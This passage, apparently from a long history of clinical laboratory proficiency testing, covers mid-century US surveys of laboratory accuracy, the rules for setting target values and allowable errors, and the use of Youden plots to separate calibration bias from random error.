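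Finkel and Rowen cite the article by Skendzel, Hanson and Civin as evidence of significant improvement between the College's surveys of 1949 and 1969. Between those years the specimens became more like patients' serum and the College admitted laboratories outside its membership, both of which should have made the later results look worse. A narrower spread despite these changes is fairly good evidence that the participating laboratories, as a group, had become more consistent. The size of the improvement is less certain and depends partly on whether extreme results were treated the same way in both years. The cause is also uncertain, because automated instruments became more common over the same period. New York City's health department saw no significant improvement in its own testing program between 1964 and 1968, though four years is a short time to detect a change that the College measured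 over twenty.

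## How much disagreement could mislead a physician

The CVs from these surveys measure how widely laboratories disagreed, but not whether the disagreement could have changed a patient's care. That judgment depends on the target value and allowable error the organizer chooses. Suppose a laboratory reports 9.7 milligrams of calcium per 100 milliliters. With a target value of 9.2 and an allowable error of 6%, the result is 5.4% too high and passes. If the organizer lowers the allowable error to 5%, the same result fails. It passes again if the organizer keeps the 5% limit but uses the participants' average of, say, 9.5 as the target.

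The National Bureau of Standards examined both choices in a national survey that it began in January 1971.

### The national survey of 1971

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare commissioned the survey to find out whether some kinds of laboratory were less accurate than others. Finkel and Miller, who worked at the Bureau, had specimens mailed to 1,195 laboratories, and about 1,000 returned results. Most were volunteers, and they ranged from family physicians' offices to firms that tested specimens from several states. Another 18 served as reference laboratories, and 16 of those did chemistry.

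Each of the two shipments included one chemistry specimen with normal concentrations and one with abnormal ones. Participants measured glucose, urea nitrogen, calcium, sodium, uric acid, total protein, cholesterol and bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in jaundice. The manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, weighed known amounts of seven of these into dialyzed serum, but it could not set the cholesterol in advance because cholesterol depends on other constituents that dialysis removed.

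Quite a few laboratories made the clerical error of ignoring the decimal point on the reporting form, which could make a result ten times too high or too low. The survey team queried roughly 500 implausible results by letter and telephone, and traced almost 200 of them to mistakes such as swapped specimens, faulty dilution or bad arithmetic. It discarded the rest and then removed other extreme results, but the deletions totaled only 1.6% of the data.

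Average chemistry results did not differ significantly between the different kinds of laboratory. Independent laboratories certified for Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, agreed with one another most closely, while physicians' offices and small Medicare hospitals agreed least. Automated methods were on average at least as accurate as manual versions of the same methods and had much less scatter. Ready-made test kits had the most scatter. Only 13% of laboratories used the technique that performed best for glucose.

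### Which value to treat as correct

A survey organizer who uses ordinary pooled serum cannot calculate how much of each analyte it contains, and so needs a substitute for the true value. Finkel and Miller could test possible substitutes against 14 known amounts, one for each of seven analytes at each of two concentrations.

| Possible target value | Differs from the known amount by more than 3% | Differs by a statistically significant amount |
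|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's own average | 4 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Mean of the reference laboratories | 5 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Mean of participants using the manufacturer's method | 5 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Mean of all participants | 8 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The last column makes the reference laboratories look better than they were. A mean of many hundreds of results has very little chance error, so even a trivial difference from the known amount is statistically significant. The reference means came from about 30 results each, so a difference had to be larger to count as significant. The middle column is the fairer comparison, and the mean of all participants does worst in it.

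The mean of the manufacturer's method differed from the known amounts by more than 3% as often as the reference mean did, but those errors were larger. Its average difference was 5.2%, compared with 2.7% for the reference laboratories and 2.6% for the manufacturer's own results.

Although the manufacturer did slightly better, Finkel and Miller preferred the reference mean. One technician had run the manufacturer's 25 repeats on one machine in a single day, so a calibration error that day would have shifted all 25. This may have happened with the normal cholesterol specimen, for which the manufacturer's average was 160 milligrams per 100 milliliters and the reference laboratories' was 133.

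A weighed amount can be wrong by the time a technician opens the vial. Warner-Lambert added enough calcium for concentrations of 9.2 and 12.2 milligrams per 100 milliliters. The reference laboratories averaged 8.7 and 11.5, and those using the best available technique for calcium averaged 9.0 and 11.7. Calcium sometimes binds to glass, so part of the gap may have been calcium stuck to the vial. Finkel and Miller therefore used both the weighed amounts and the results of the best technique for calcium.

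A large majority of laboratories can also be wrong together. The average bilirubin result for the normal specimen was too high with every technique that enough laboratories used to allow a comparison.

The cholesterol results show how such a majority can distort a grade. For the abnormal specimen, the reference laboratories averaged 74 and the manufacturer 70, while the participants' group averages combine to about 94. Most participants used techniques that skipped a preliminary extraction step. Among the accredited hospitals, 18 laboratories used an automated technique with extraction, and they averaged 71. If the organizer had taken the participants' mean as the target, those 18 would have appeared about 24% too low, although they were probably among the most accurate in the survey. This is not certain, because nobody had added a known weight of cholesterol to the specimen, but the reference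 laboratories and the manufacturer obtained similar averages.

A more recent case is clearer because the true value was measured independently. In *Proficiency Testing*, Horowitz and Roberts describe a specimen from a woman whose testosterone was 7.4 nanograms per 100 milliliters. Of the 50 laboratories that tested it, the 18 using one commercial method averaged 33.4 and the 17 using another averaged 20.2. None of these 35 reported a value as low as the true one. A laboratory that reported 33 would have almost exactly matched the average for its method, with a result more than four times the true value.

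Organizers still grade laboratories within method groups because processed survey material can affect methods differently than patients' blood does. A laboratory with good patient results could therefore fail against a single target. The College of American Pathologists graded one specimen of fresh frozen serum both ways. According to its *2003 fresh frozen human serum sample* (2003), each laboratory received one grade based on its method group and another based on reference measurements, and the College did not report the second grade to regulators.

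### Tonks's rule

An organizer who has settled on a target value still has to set an allowable error. *The evolution and limitations of accuracy and precision standards* (Doumas, 1997) sorts the main proposals by whether they start from the normal range, natural variation in the body, or the size of change that matters medically.

The best-known rule of the first kind comes from a survey of 170 Canadian laboratories that Tonks (1963) described in *A study of the accuracy and precision of clinical chemistry determinations*. This is the Canadian survey whose results Finkel and Miller found more variable than their own. They give his formula as

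allowable error (%) = ± 100 × (one quarter of the width of the normal range) ÷ (midpoint of the normal range),

with a maximum of 10%. For sodium, with a normal range of 135 to 145, a quarter of the width is 2.5 and the midpoint is 140, so the allowable error is 1.8%.

The normal ranges for glucose and calcium in *Labstand* (1978), an article on a computer system for reporting test results, give the following limits. All amounts are in milligrams per 100 milliliters.

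| | Glucose | Calcium |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | 65 to 110 | 8.5 to 11.0 |
| One quarter of the width | 11.25 | 0.625 |
| Midpoint | 87.5 | 9.75 |
| Formula | 12.9% | 6.4% |
| Allowable error after the 10% maximum | 10% | 6.4% |

The limit is a quarter of the normal range for a statistical reason. A normal range usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people and is about four standard deviations wide, so a quarter of it is about one standard deviation of the natural variation between healthy people. If 95% of a laboratory's errors fall within that limit, their standard deviation is about half the natural one. *Requirements for Analytical Performance in Clinical Chemistry*, a Rotterdam medical thesis (Elion-Gerritzen, 1978), likewise describes Tonks's rule as a ratio of about two to one between natural variation and laboratory variation.

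The rule is easy to apply, and it allows less error for analytes that the body controls tightly. Its weakness is that laboratories measure the normal range themselves. Finkel and Miller objected that the range includes laboratory error as well as differences between people. A laboratory with scattered results finds a wider normal range among healthy people, so the rule allows it more error.

The allowable error depends noticeably on the choice of normal range. Elion-Gerritzen collected the ranges that 12 hospital laboratories used. Tonks's formula, applied to their calcium ranges, gives allowable errors from 3.4% to 5.1%, all stricter than the 6.4% in the table. A result 4% from the target would pass or fail depending on which laboratory's range the organizer used.

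She also questioned whether the rule addresses a physician's problem. A laboratory that satisfies it can tell the top of the normal range from the bottom, but a physician wants to know whether a result is high enough to require action.

The Center for Disease Control, which ran a federal testing program, combined a similar rule with its participants' results. Finkel and Miller explain that it calculated three sets of limits. The first covered the central 95% of volunteer laboratories' results, and the second ran from the lowest to the highest reference laboratory result. For specimens in the normal range, the third allowed a quarter of that range on either side of the reference laboratories' median. The Center accepted any result between the lowest of the three lower limits and the highest of the three upper limits.

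With a reference median of 9.2 for calcium and *Labstand*'s normal range, the medical limits would be about 8.6 and 9.8. But if the central 95% of volunteers reported values from 8.0 to 10.4, the Center would accept any value in that range. At most 5% of the volunteers could fail, however poor they were as a group. Such limits identify the worst laboratories, but the pass rate is almost no help in judging whether the others are good enough for patients.

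### Limits from physicians' judgment

Roy Barnett was a hospital pathologist in Connecticut who later advised Finkel and Miller on their survey. In *Medical Significance of Laboratory Results*, Barnett (1968) asked how accurate laboratory work must be for the people who use the results. He wrote that any answer would be temporary because medical knowledge and technology change. Elion-Gerritzen describes the limits Barnett proposed as a synthesis of the opinions of clinicians and laboratory specialists.

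In the same year, a College subcommittee on medical usefulness listed principles for such limits but gave no numbers. It wanted the greatest accuracy at concentrations where physicians decide on a diagnosis or treatment. It opposed paying for more accuracy than physicians could use and suggested that a somewhat imprecise method might be better than a precise one that occasionally went badly wrong.

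Elion-Gerritzen tested this approach by interviewing 63 specialists in internal medicine, most of them in the Netherlands. She asked each one to imagine a patient with a given abnormal result and to name the smallest change that would count as an improvement. Meanwhile, the laboratories in their 12 hospitals measured two control materials ten times each. She treated three times a laboratory's CV as the smallest difference between two results that was unlikely to be chance. (The standard deviation of the difference between two results is √2 times that of a single result. With ten measurements the usual multiplier is 2.26, and 2.26 × √2 is about 3.2, which she rounded to 3.)

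| | Calcium | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting result, mg per 100 ml | 11.4 | 252 |
| Average change physicians considered significant | 4.6% | 15.5% |
| Smallest change a typical laboratory could detect | 5.4% | 14.4% |

Laboratories could barely detect the change in glucose that mattered to the average physician, and they could not detect the change in calcium that did. When asked which tests needed greater accuracy, 19 of the 63 physicians named calcium.

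Physicians also disagree with each other, which an average doesn't show. Elion-Gerritzen asked them what result would prompt them to act, for example by repeating a test or changing a diet, for an outpatient with vague complaints and a normal physical examination. Their answers for the upper limit of calcium had a CV of 4.0%. The laboratories' average results for the same calcium specimens had a CV of no more than 3.0%, so the physicians disagreed more about when to act than the laboratories did about the amount of calcium. More than once, one physician considered a value worryingly low while another, sometimes in the same hospital, considered it worryingly high. The physicians also preferred even numbers and figures ending in 0 or 5.

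Ernest Cotlove and his colleagues at the National Institutes of Health objected instead that physicians learn what a meaningful change looks like from laboratory results that already contain error. If the results are unreliable, physicians may learn to ignore small changes. An organizer who then asks for their opinion will set generous limits for the laboratories that caused the problem.

Elion-Gerritzen's interviews only partly support this objection. She found no general tendency for physicians to demand larger changes where the laboratory was less precise. But for creatinine, a waste product that indicates how well the kidneys work, physicians at the two hospitals with the least precise laboratories named the largest changes. Physicians' judgment is still the most direct evidence of what might mislead them, but a survey organizer should report how much they disagree as well as their average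 answer.

### Limits from natural variation

Fraser, in *Biological variation*, describes a hospital patient whose sodium rose overnight from 141 to 143 and whose potassium rose from 3.5 to 4.2. The senior physician considered the patient stable and asked what the change meant. Concentrations in the blood vary from day to day even in people whose condition has not changed. Laboratory error adds to that variation, so a physician can recognize a real change only if it is larger than both together.

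*Biological variation and quality for POCT*, a guide to testing at the bedside and in clinics, gives the formula for the smallest such change:

smallest real change (%) = √2 × 1.96 × √(laboratory CV² + natural CV²).

The factor of √2 accounts for the physician comparing two results, and 1.96 limits false alarms to about one in twenty. Cholesterol has a natural CV of about 6% within one person. With a perfect laboratory, the smallest change a physician could rely on would be about 17%. A laboratory CV of 3% raises this to 19%, and a CV of 10% raises it to 32%.

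This arithmetic is the usual justification for keeping laboratory variation to half of natural variation or less. If natural variation is 1 and laboratory variation is 0.5, the total is √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, so the laboratory adds only 12%. When the two are equal, the laboratory adds 41%.

Finkel and Miller adopted the one-half rule from research by Donald Young, Cotlove and others at the National Institutes of Health, and applied it to the combined variation within and between healthy people. For calcium, the rule required a standard deviation of 0.046 milligrams per 100 milliliters, but the Institutes' reference laboratory achieved only 0.085 when it repeated the test over 30 days. Where current methods could not meet the rule, Finkel and Miller therefore set a looser limit of one and a half times the best achievable standard deviation, including the small differences between vials. For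 the normal calcium specimen, this came to about 0.15, or 1.6% of the target. The limit for the normal glucose specimen was 3.3, or 4%.

Tonks's allowable errors of 6.4% and 10% are much larger than Finkel and Miller's limits, partly because the limits are defined differently. Both approaches aim for laboratory variation about half as large as natural variation, but Tonks's limit allows about two laboratory standard deviations on each side, while Finkel and Miller's allows one.

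Organizers have not agreed on an answer since. For sodium, one of the oldest tests, current limits range from 0.9% to 5%, according to Westgard, which publishes guidance on laboratory quality.

### What the 28% figure means

Finkel and Miller called a result medically useful if it was close enough to the target that a physician could follow changes in one patient using results from different laboratories. They used this standard in two ways, leaving out bilirubin because they had no figures for its natural variation.

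They considered precision first. Participants generally agreed closely enough on only one of the seven remaining analytes, cholesterol. The reference laboratories agreed closely enough on all but glucose and calcium.

They then estimated how often a laboratory would reproduce a correct result. For each analyte, they took a random quarter of the reports from the first shipment and plotted each laboratory as a point, with its result for the normal specimen on one axis and its result for the abnormal specimen on the other. They drew a box around the two target values, extending one acceptable standard deviation in each direction. On average, only 28% of the laboratories fell inside the box.

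Laboratories with no bias and exactly the standard deviation that Finkel and Miller considered acceptable would have scored between 47% and 68% on this test, so 28% should be compared with that range instead of with 100%. In a bell curve, 68% of results lie within one standard deviation of the center. If a laboratory's errors on the two specimens are unrelated, the chance that both results fall within the limits is 68% of 68%, or about 47%. If it makes the same relative error on both, the chance is 68%.

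The test was so strict that even the reference laboratories often failed it. More than half of their results were acceptable for five analytes, but half or fewer were acceptable for glucose and calcium. Their average for the normal calcium specimen was 8.7, which would have failed whether the target was the weighed amount of 9.2 or the best technique's value of 9.0.

The choice of target also affected the score. Participants met the precision standard for cholesterol, yet no group had more than half of its cholesterol results in the box. For the abnormal specimen, the target was the reference laboratories' average of 74, and results could differ from it by up to 15. The participants' results averaged 94, with a standard deviation of about 15. If those results followed a bell curve, only about 36% would lie between 59 and 89. About two-thirds would have passed if the target had been the participants'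 own average.

### How the verdict changes with a looser limit

Finkel and Miller reasonably considered patients whose results come from several laboratories, since people move and physicians change laboratories or use more than one. But when one laboratory performs all of a patient's tests, a steady bias raises or lowers every result by about the same amount, so it mostly cancels out when the physician compares them.

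Changing laboratories makes a large difference for cholesterol. The laboratories in Elion-Gerritzen's study typically had a CV of 3.4% when they repeated the same test. If a patient with a cholesterol of 250 stayed with one of them, the result would have to change by about 48 milligrams for a physician to be reasonably sure the change was real. In the 1971 survey, the CV between laboratories was about 10% for the normal specimen, so if the patient changed laboratories, the result would have to change by about 81 milligrams.

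In a single diagnosis, an error matters only if it moves the result across a level at which the physician would act differently. Westgard's *Medical Decision Levels* gives 7.0, 11.0 and 13.5 milligrams per 100 milliliters as decision levels for calcium. The abnormal specimen in the 1971 survey contained 12.2. A laboratory that reported 12.5 would have failed Finkel and Miller's test, which allowed an error of about 0.16, but a physician would have treated the patient the same way. The result would have had to be about 10% too low to fall below 11.0. But if a patient's true value is 10.9, a result just over 1% too high is enough to cross that level.

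The survey's glucose specimens contained 82 and 304 milligrams per 100 milliliters, both far from any borderline. Under *Labstand*'s normal range, a laboratory's result would have had to be 34% too high for the first specimen, or 64% too low for the second, before a physician would be likely to mistake a healthy person for a diabetic patient or the reverse. Finkel and Miller failed results that were wrong by more than 4%, so a low score on these specimens is weak evidence that laboratories were causing wrong diagnoses of diabetes. Testing that directly would require specimens close to the levels at which physicians change their decisions.

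We can estimate the effect of widening the limits by assuming that the results follow a bell curve centered on the target. The lower and upper figures in each range again depend on whether a laboratory's errors on the two specimens are unrelated or the same.

| Limit on each side of the target | Both results acceptable, laboratories that just meet the precision standard | Both results acceptable, 1971 participants |
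|---|---|---|
| Finkel and Miller's limit | 47% to 68% | 28% (reported) |
| Twice that limit | 91% to 95% | 53% to 72% |
| Three times that limit | more than 99% | 72% to 94% |

These figures are rough. The 28% is an average over seven analytes, and the share of acceptable results would rise differently for an analyte with a large shared bias, such as cholesterol. Finkel and Miller noticed that laboratories that were too high on one specimen tended to be too high on the other, which is a sign of bias. The true figures for the 1971 participants are therefore probably toward the lower end of each range.

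Dropping the requirement that both results be acceptable could also raise the share of laboratories that met the original limit. If a laboratory's errors on the two specimens were unrelated, 53% of laboratories would have been within the limit for any one specimen, because 53% of 53% is 28%. The share would remain 28% if the errors were the same.

Twice Finkel and Miller's limit is a reasonable standard for a single result, since about 95% of results from an unbiased laboratory with acceptable precision would meet it. It is 8% for the normal glucose specimen and a little over 3% for calcium, which is still stricter than Tonks's rule. Between 28% and 47% of laboratories would have exceeded it for at least one of the two concentrations. When a patient changed laboratories in the early 1970s, a difference between the two laboratories' results was often not enough reason to change treatment.

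## Separating calibration errors, method differences and chance

Laboratories can disagree for several reasons, and the size of the disagreement does not identify the reason. Take two invented groups of laboratories that measure the same glucose specimen. Laboratories in the steady group repeat their own results closely, but many have a sizable bias, some high and some low. Laboratories in the erratic group have smaller biases and more scatter from one measurement to the next. In both groups, a result is still the true value plus the laboratory's bias plus random error. If bias and random error are unrelated, their variances add. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

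| Group | Standard deviation of biases | Standard deviation of random error | Variance of results | Standard deviation of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.6 | 2.8 | 21 + 8 = 29 | 5.4 |
| Erratic | 2.8 | 4.6 | 8 + 21 = 29 | 5.4 |

The spread alone does not distinguish the steady group from the erratic one, because both have a standard deviation of 5.4. If a new standard solution removed every bias, the standard deviation would fall to 2.8 in the steady group but only to 4.6 in the erratic one.

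The organizer could tell the groups apart by asking every laboratory to repeat the test many times. In 1959, W. J. Youden, a statistician at the National Bureau of Standards, published a method that needs only two results from each laboratory.

### Youden's two-specimen plot

The organizer sends every laboratory two specimens with slightly different concentrations, and each laboratory measures each specimen once. The organizer then plots each laboratory as one point on a graph, with one result on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical axis. MedCalc's *Youden plot*, a software maker's guide, specifies the same scale for both axes. The center of the graph is at the two target values or, if the organizer has none, at the two medians.

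Random error affects a laboratory's two results independently. With random error alone, a laboratory is as likely to be high on one specimen and low on the other as to be high on both. *Youden plots*, a guide from the European air-pollution monitoring program EMEP, describes the resulting points as evenly spread over all four quarters of the graph. Bias raises or lowers both results together, which moves the point along a 45-degree line. The more the laboratories' biases vary, the more elongated the cloud of points becomes.

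Two portions of the same specimen would produce the same patterns, but a technician who has just read 150 may expect to read 150 again. Ku (1969) reprinted Youden's 1959 article and his article on instruments that drift in *Precision Measurement and Calibration*. In the latter, Youden warns that people who judge precision from successive readings of one object tend to be too optimistic. When the objects differ, the observer cannot anticipate the next reading.

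The plot also gives a rough diagnosis for each laboratory. NIST's *Youden PT Analysis Supplement for OWM PT Reports* (2023), a guide from the Bureau's successor, explains how to split a laboratory's error with a right triangle. The organizer draws a perpendicular from the laboratory's point to the 45-degree line. The distance along the line from the center to the perpendicular measures the error that the two results share. The length of the perpendicular measures the error that they do not share. Here are possible errors for laboratories B and C from the earlier example, in milligrams:

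| Laboratory | Errors on the two specimens | Distance along the line | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (weak standard solution) | +14 and +16 | 21.2 | 1.4 |
| C (scattered results, no bias) | +12 and −6 | 4.2 | 12.7 |

Dividing the distance along the line by √2 gives the average error, which is 15 milligrams for B and 3 for C. C has no bias, so its average error is due to chance. A second pair of specimens would probably give C a different average, while B's would stay near 15.

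### Estimating bias and random error for the whole group

The organizer can also calculate how much of the group's disagreement comes from bias. Call the true values T₁ and T₂, the laboratory's bias B, and its two random errors e₁ and e₂. If the bias is the same at both concentrations,

sum of the two results = T₁ + T₂ + 2B + e₁ + e₂

difference between them = T₁ − T₂ + e₁ − e₂.

The true values are the same for every laboratory, so they do not contribute to the variance between laboratories. The bias cancels out of the difference. In the sum it counts twice, and doubling a quantity quadruples its variance. Therefore

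variance of sums = 4 × bias variance + 2 × random variance

variance of differences = 2 × random variance.

Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

bias variance = (variance of sums − variance of differences) ÷ 4

random variance = variance of differences ÷ 2.

Suppose the sums have a standard deviation of 10 and the differences a standard deviation of 4, so their variances are 100 and 16. The bias variance is (100 − 16) ÷ 4 = 21, so the standard deviation of the biases is about 4.6. The random variance is 16 ÷ 2 = 8, so the standard deviation of random error is about 2.8, smaller than that of the biases.

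The calculation also helps the organizer decide which laboratories to contact about calibration. If there were no bias, about 95% of the points would lie inside a circle around the center with a radius of 2.45 random standard deviations, or 6.9 milligrams in this example. A laboratory whose point is outside that circle and close to the 45-degree line probably has a bias.

With few laboratories, the estimates are rough, and the sums can vary more than the differences by chance even if no laboratory is biased. With 13 unbiased laboratories, the ratio of the two variances would exceed about 2.7 one time in 20. Here it is 100 ÷ 16, or 6.25, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the sums vary less than the differences, the formula gives a negative bias variance, which is impossible. The organizer can then conclude only that the survey did not detect differences in bias.

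The method has three blind spots:

- A bias that every laboratory shares moves the whole cloud without stretching it, so it does not affect either variance. EMEP draws lines at both the expected values and the participants' medians, and a gap between them reveals a shared bias.
- A fault that lasts one day looks like a permanent bias if the laboratory tests both specimens that day. Only another round can tell them apart.
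- An interfering substance in just one specimen looks like random error, because it moves a laboratory's point off the line. Yet the laboratory would get the same wrong result if it repeated the test. Roger Gilbert found method differences of this kind in the College's 1969 survey.

### When bias grows with concentration

A weak standard solution makes every result too high by the same percentage, so the error in milligrams is larger for a more concentrated specimen. If two specimens differ widely in concentration, subtracting one result from the other no longer cancels the bias.

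The glucose specimens in the 1971 national survey contained 82 and 304 milligrams per 100 milliliters. If laboratories measured them with no random error, but their standard solutions were wrong by percentages with a standard deviation of 5%, the differences between each laboratory's two results would have a standard deviation of 5% of 222, or 11.1 milligrams. From this, the formula would give a standard deviation of 7.8 milligrams for random error, although there was none, and almost the same figure, 7.9, for bias. An organizer who trusted the formula would attribute about half of the problem to chance, when all of it came from calibration.

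On a graph with equal scales, these laboratories would also line up at about 75 degrees instead of 45.

Youden avoided this by requiring similar concentrations. With specimens of 100 and 110 milligrams, the same faulty standards would produce a false random standard deviation of only 0.35. But as R-bloggers' *Making Youden Plots in R* points out, this requirement is awkward in medicine, where organizers often want to test both normal and abnormal concentrations. One solution is to express each result as a percentage of its target value before calculating sums and differences. A 5% error is then the same size on both axes.

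Another option is to plot standardized scores, which the international chemistry union (IUPAC) allows in its definition *Youden plot*. Its example plots the scores of 218 laboratories that measured creatinine in urine for an Australian program. However, if the organizer divides by the participants' own standard deviation, the calculation gives only the share of the variance that comes from bias, and can't be used to tell whether the biases are large enough to matter to a patient.

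### The bilirubin survey of 13 laboratories

Bilirubin tests are hard to calibrate because bilirubin barely dissolves in water and breaks down in light, which makes a reliable standard solution difficult to prepare. Errors can be serious, because high bilirubin can damage a newborn's brain. Physicians treat it with light or, in severe cases, by replacing the baby's blood. According to the College of American Pathologists' *Educational Discussion* (2015), they may decide to treat at 15, 20, 25 or 30 milligrams per 100 milliliters, depending on how mature the baby was at birth. A laboratory whose results are 10% too low would report 18 for a baby whose true value is 20.

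In *Analysis of a Bilirubin Survey* (*Pediatrics*, 1962), Westphal, Viergiver and Roth described a survey of 13 laboratories. Each laboratory's results varied little, but the laboratories differed widely from one another. The average of all their results was still close to the true value. The proposed cause of the differences between laboratories was faulty calibration.

Careless work is unlikely to be the main cause, because results within each laboratory varied little, and a careless technician would not keep getting nearly the same wrong answer. A fault in a method most of the laboratories shared is also unlikely, because it would have moved the average away from the true value. That leaves errors particular to each laboratory, some high and some low. Bad standard solutions would produce this pattern, but so would a badly adjusted colorimeter or a laboratory's habit of reading the color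 too early.

A similar pattern persisted a generation later. Vreman, Verter and colleagues (1996), in *Interlaboratory variability of bilirubin measurements*, compared laboratories' results with target values at three concentrations. Four laboratories were consistently low, six consistently high, and four were within 4% of the target at every concentration. Each laboratory's results stayed fairly constant during the study, so one-day faults cannot explain the differences. Each laboratory's error was also in the same direction at all three concentrations, as one would expect from a faulty standard.

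### Causes in the 1971 national survey

Finkel and Miller drew a version of Youden's plots to judge medical usefulness in the 1971 survey. The unacceptable results tended to cluster about a 45-degree line, and Finkel and Miller listed four known causes of such systematic error: miscalibrated equipment, inadequate calibration specimens, procedures that laboratories applied incorrectly, and bias inherent in a procedure. The clustering is good evidence that chance was not the main reason for failure, but because any of the four causes can produce it, it does not show whether the laboratories needed better standards, training or methods.

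Finkel and Miller's comparison of methods helps narrow this down. They ranked the techniques for each analyte by how closely different laboratories' results agreed, with 1 being the closest. To avoid crediting a technique for the skill of its users, they compared techniques within each type of laboratory. For six analytes, they could rank automated and manual versions of the same chemical or physical method.

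| Analyte | Automated | Manual | Kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urea nitrogen | 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bilirubin | 1 | 3 | not ranked |
| Cholesterol, without extraction | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Uric acid | 1 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Sodium | 1 | 2 | not ranked |
| Total protein | 1 | 2 | not ranked |

Automated techniques also ranked first for glucose and calcium, and kits ranked last for both. But kits were among the most successful techniques in the same survey for counting red and white blood cells, so a kit is not necessarily imprecise.

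The rankings do not show why automation helped. Finkel and Miller could not obtain the repeated measurements needed to assess precision within individual laboratories, so their scatter figures include differences in bias between laboratories as well as random error. A machine may have reduced the random error by timing every reaction identically, or its users may have had better calibration materials.

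Cholesterol results from laboratories licensed for interstate work show that automation did not correct a method's own bias. Amounts are in milligrams per 100 milliliters.

| Technique | Normal specimen: mean (standard deviation) | Abnormal specimen: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, without extraction | 151 (11.3) | 101 (13.0) |
| Automated, without extraction | 149 (8.9) | 95 (8.9) |
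| Automated, with extraction | 127 (18.9) | 72 (8.1) |
| Reference laboratories, all techniques | 133 | 74 |

The automated version of the technique without extraction had less scatter than the manual version, but its average was still far too high for both specimens. Weak standard solutions do not explain this well, because they would raise both averages by the same percentage. The automated average was 16 milligrams (12%) too high for the normal specimen. A 12% error would have added only about 9 milligrams to the abnormal specimen, which had a lower concentration, but that average was 21 milligrams too high. An interfering substance or another fault in the technique fits these figures better. The technique with extraction came closer to the reference averages, although it had only about 15 results per specimen.

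The dialyzed specimens could also hide a method's faults. Folin-Wu tended to read high on patients' blood, but it was one of only three glucose techniques whose averages did not differ significantly from the known amount at either concentration, probably because dialysis had removed the interfering substances.

Differences between methods were not the main source of the spread. For most analytes, the standard deviation among users of one typical technique was about as large as the standard deviation of all results, so most of the disagreement would have remained if every laboratory had adopted that technique. Adopting the best technique would have reduced the disagreement more. Laboratories that used the best technique agreed closely enough for medical purposes on five analytes, compared with one for all participants. But these laboratories may also have been better run, which may explain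 some of their closer agreement.

### Which remedy fits which cause

A shared calibrator is one certified standard that every laboratory uses. It helps when each laboratory's results are consistent but the laboratories disagree by a roughly constant percentage, as was probably true of the 13 bilirubin laboratories. The calibrator must be accurate, because an error in it would affect every laboratory's results.

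If all the laboratories that use a method are wrong in the same direction, they need a better method. Calibrating with a perfect solution of pure cholesterol would not have helped a laboratory whose method also responded to something else in serum. Marking each point on a Youden plot with the laboratory's method makes it easy to see when laboratories that share a method also share an error.

Training and internal control suit laboratories whose points lie far from the 45-degree line. The directors' 1946 complaints about untrained staff are most plausible for these laboratories. Training can also remove some biases, such as the bias that results when a technician always stops a reaction too soon. The remedy for clerical mistakes is to check paperwork. Finkel and Miller discarded 3.8% of the results from family physicians' offices as too extreme, compared with 1.3% from interstate laboratories.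 They noted that physicians' offices were among the laboratories with little experience of such reporting forms.

A laboratory can look for drift on its own by testing the same control material regularly. Youden's article on drift describes a simple check. The chemist squares the difference between each result and the next, adds up the squares, and divides the total by the sum of the squared differences between each result and the average. If the results have no trend, this ratio should be close to 2. A slow drift lowers it because neighboring results stay close together while the results as a whole spread further from their average. For 20 results, a ratio below 1.30 is a reason to suspect a trend.

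The choice of remedy affects how much a laboratory system gains from its spending. In the steady group, halving every laboratory's random error would reduce the standard deviation of results only from 5.4 to 4.8. In the erratic group, the same change would reduce it to 3.6, a larger reduction than a perfect shared calibrator could achieve there.

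## How the findings led to shared standards and federal regulation

The College of American Pathologists concluded from its 1949 survey that laboratories needed standardization, and it offered its first standard solutions in 1951. It later added regular surveys and an inspection program. Congress did not move to regulate clinical laboratories until the mid-1960s, when Medicare began paying for tests and a television investigation embarrassed mail-order laboratories.

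### What the profession could correct

A chemist could use a certified solution to replace or check a homemade standard. In the earlier invented example, laboratory B would have measured a certified 100-milligram glucose solution as 110 and discovered that its standard was weak. Like the 1949 survey solutions, the certified solution would not have revealed losses during extraction or interference from other substances in serum.

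Control charts help detect day-to-day changes in a laboratory's measurements. Factories already used them to monitor production when Stanley Levey and E. R. Jennings proposed them for clinical laboratories in the *American Journal of Clinical Pathology* in 1950. In a simple version, the chemist measures the same control serum for about 20 days and calculates the mean and standard deviation, say 150 and 3 milligrams. The chemist draws a line at 150 and limits two standard deviations away, at 144 and 156, then tests the serum every day alongside patients' specimens and plots the result. If a new bottle of standard solution makes every result 10% too high, the next point is about 165, and the chemist can hold back that day's reports.

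About one result in 20 falls outside these limits by chance, so a laboratory with ten charts would have at least one false alarm on more than a third of days. Limits of three standard deviations avoid most false alarms but miss smaller shifts. A more serious weakness is that the center line is the laboratory's own average. If the chemist was already using the faulty bottle when drawing the chart, the line would be at 165, and the results would look steady until the first correct bottle set off the alarm.

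The College's surveys could reveal a lasting bias of this kind, but even with quarterly mailings, a fault that began just after one could go unnoticed for three months, so a laboratory needed both checks.

The College's inspection and accreditation program, which began in 1962, dealt with management. Inspectors can find faults that testing mailed specimens does not reveal or explain. Time's *Larceny in the Labs* gives examples from New York City, where health department investigators made unannounced visits to commercial laboratories. In an apartment kitchenette, they found a technician timing blood clots with a broken stopwatch. Some laboratories performed "sink tests", pouring specimens down the drain and reporting negative results. A survey might have detected errors caused by the stopwatch, but a laboratory could pour patients' specimens away and still test a survey specimen with care.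 But an inspector could easily overlook a weak standard solution in a tidy laboratory with qualified staff.

Written national standards for reagents and equipment came later. In April 1968 the College's standards committee led the founding of a National Committee on Clinical Laboratory Standards. Brooke's 1970 article, *Quality Clinical Laboratory Services for the American People*, counted 50 members, 31 of them from industry. The standards could work only if manufacturers took part, because a bad batch of a commercial reagent could bias results at every laboratory that bought it. The National Bureau of Standards was also preparing ten standard materials for clinical chemistry.

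### The CBS investigation of 1965

On June 22, 1965, Walter Cronkite introduced the first of three CBS News reports on laboratories that received patients' specimens by mail. *United Medical Laboratories, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (Johnsen, 1968), a judge's opinion in a libel suit over the broadcasts, reprints their texts.

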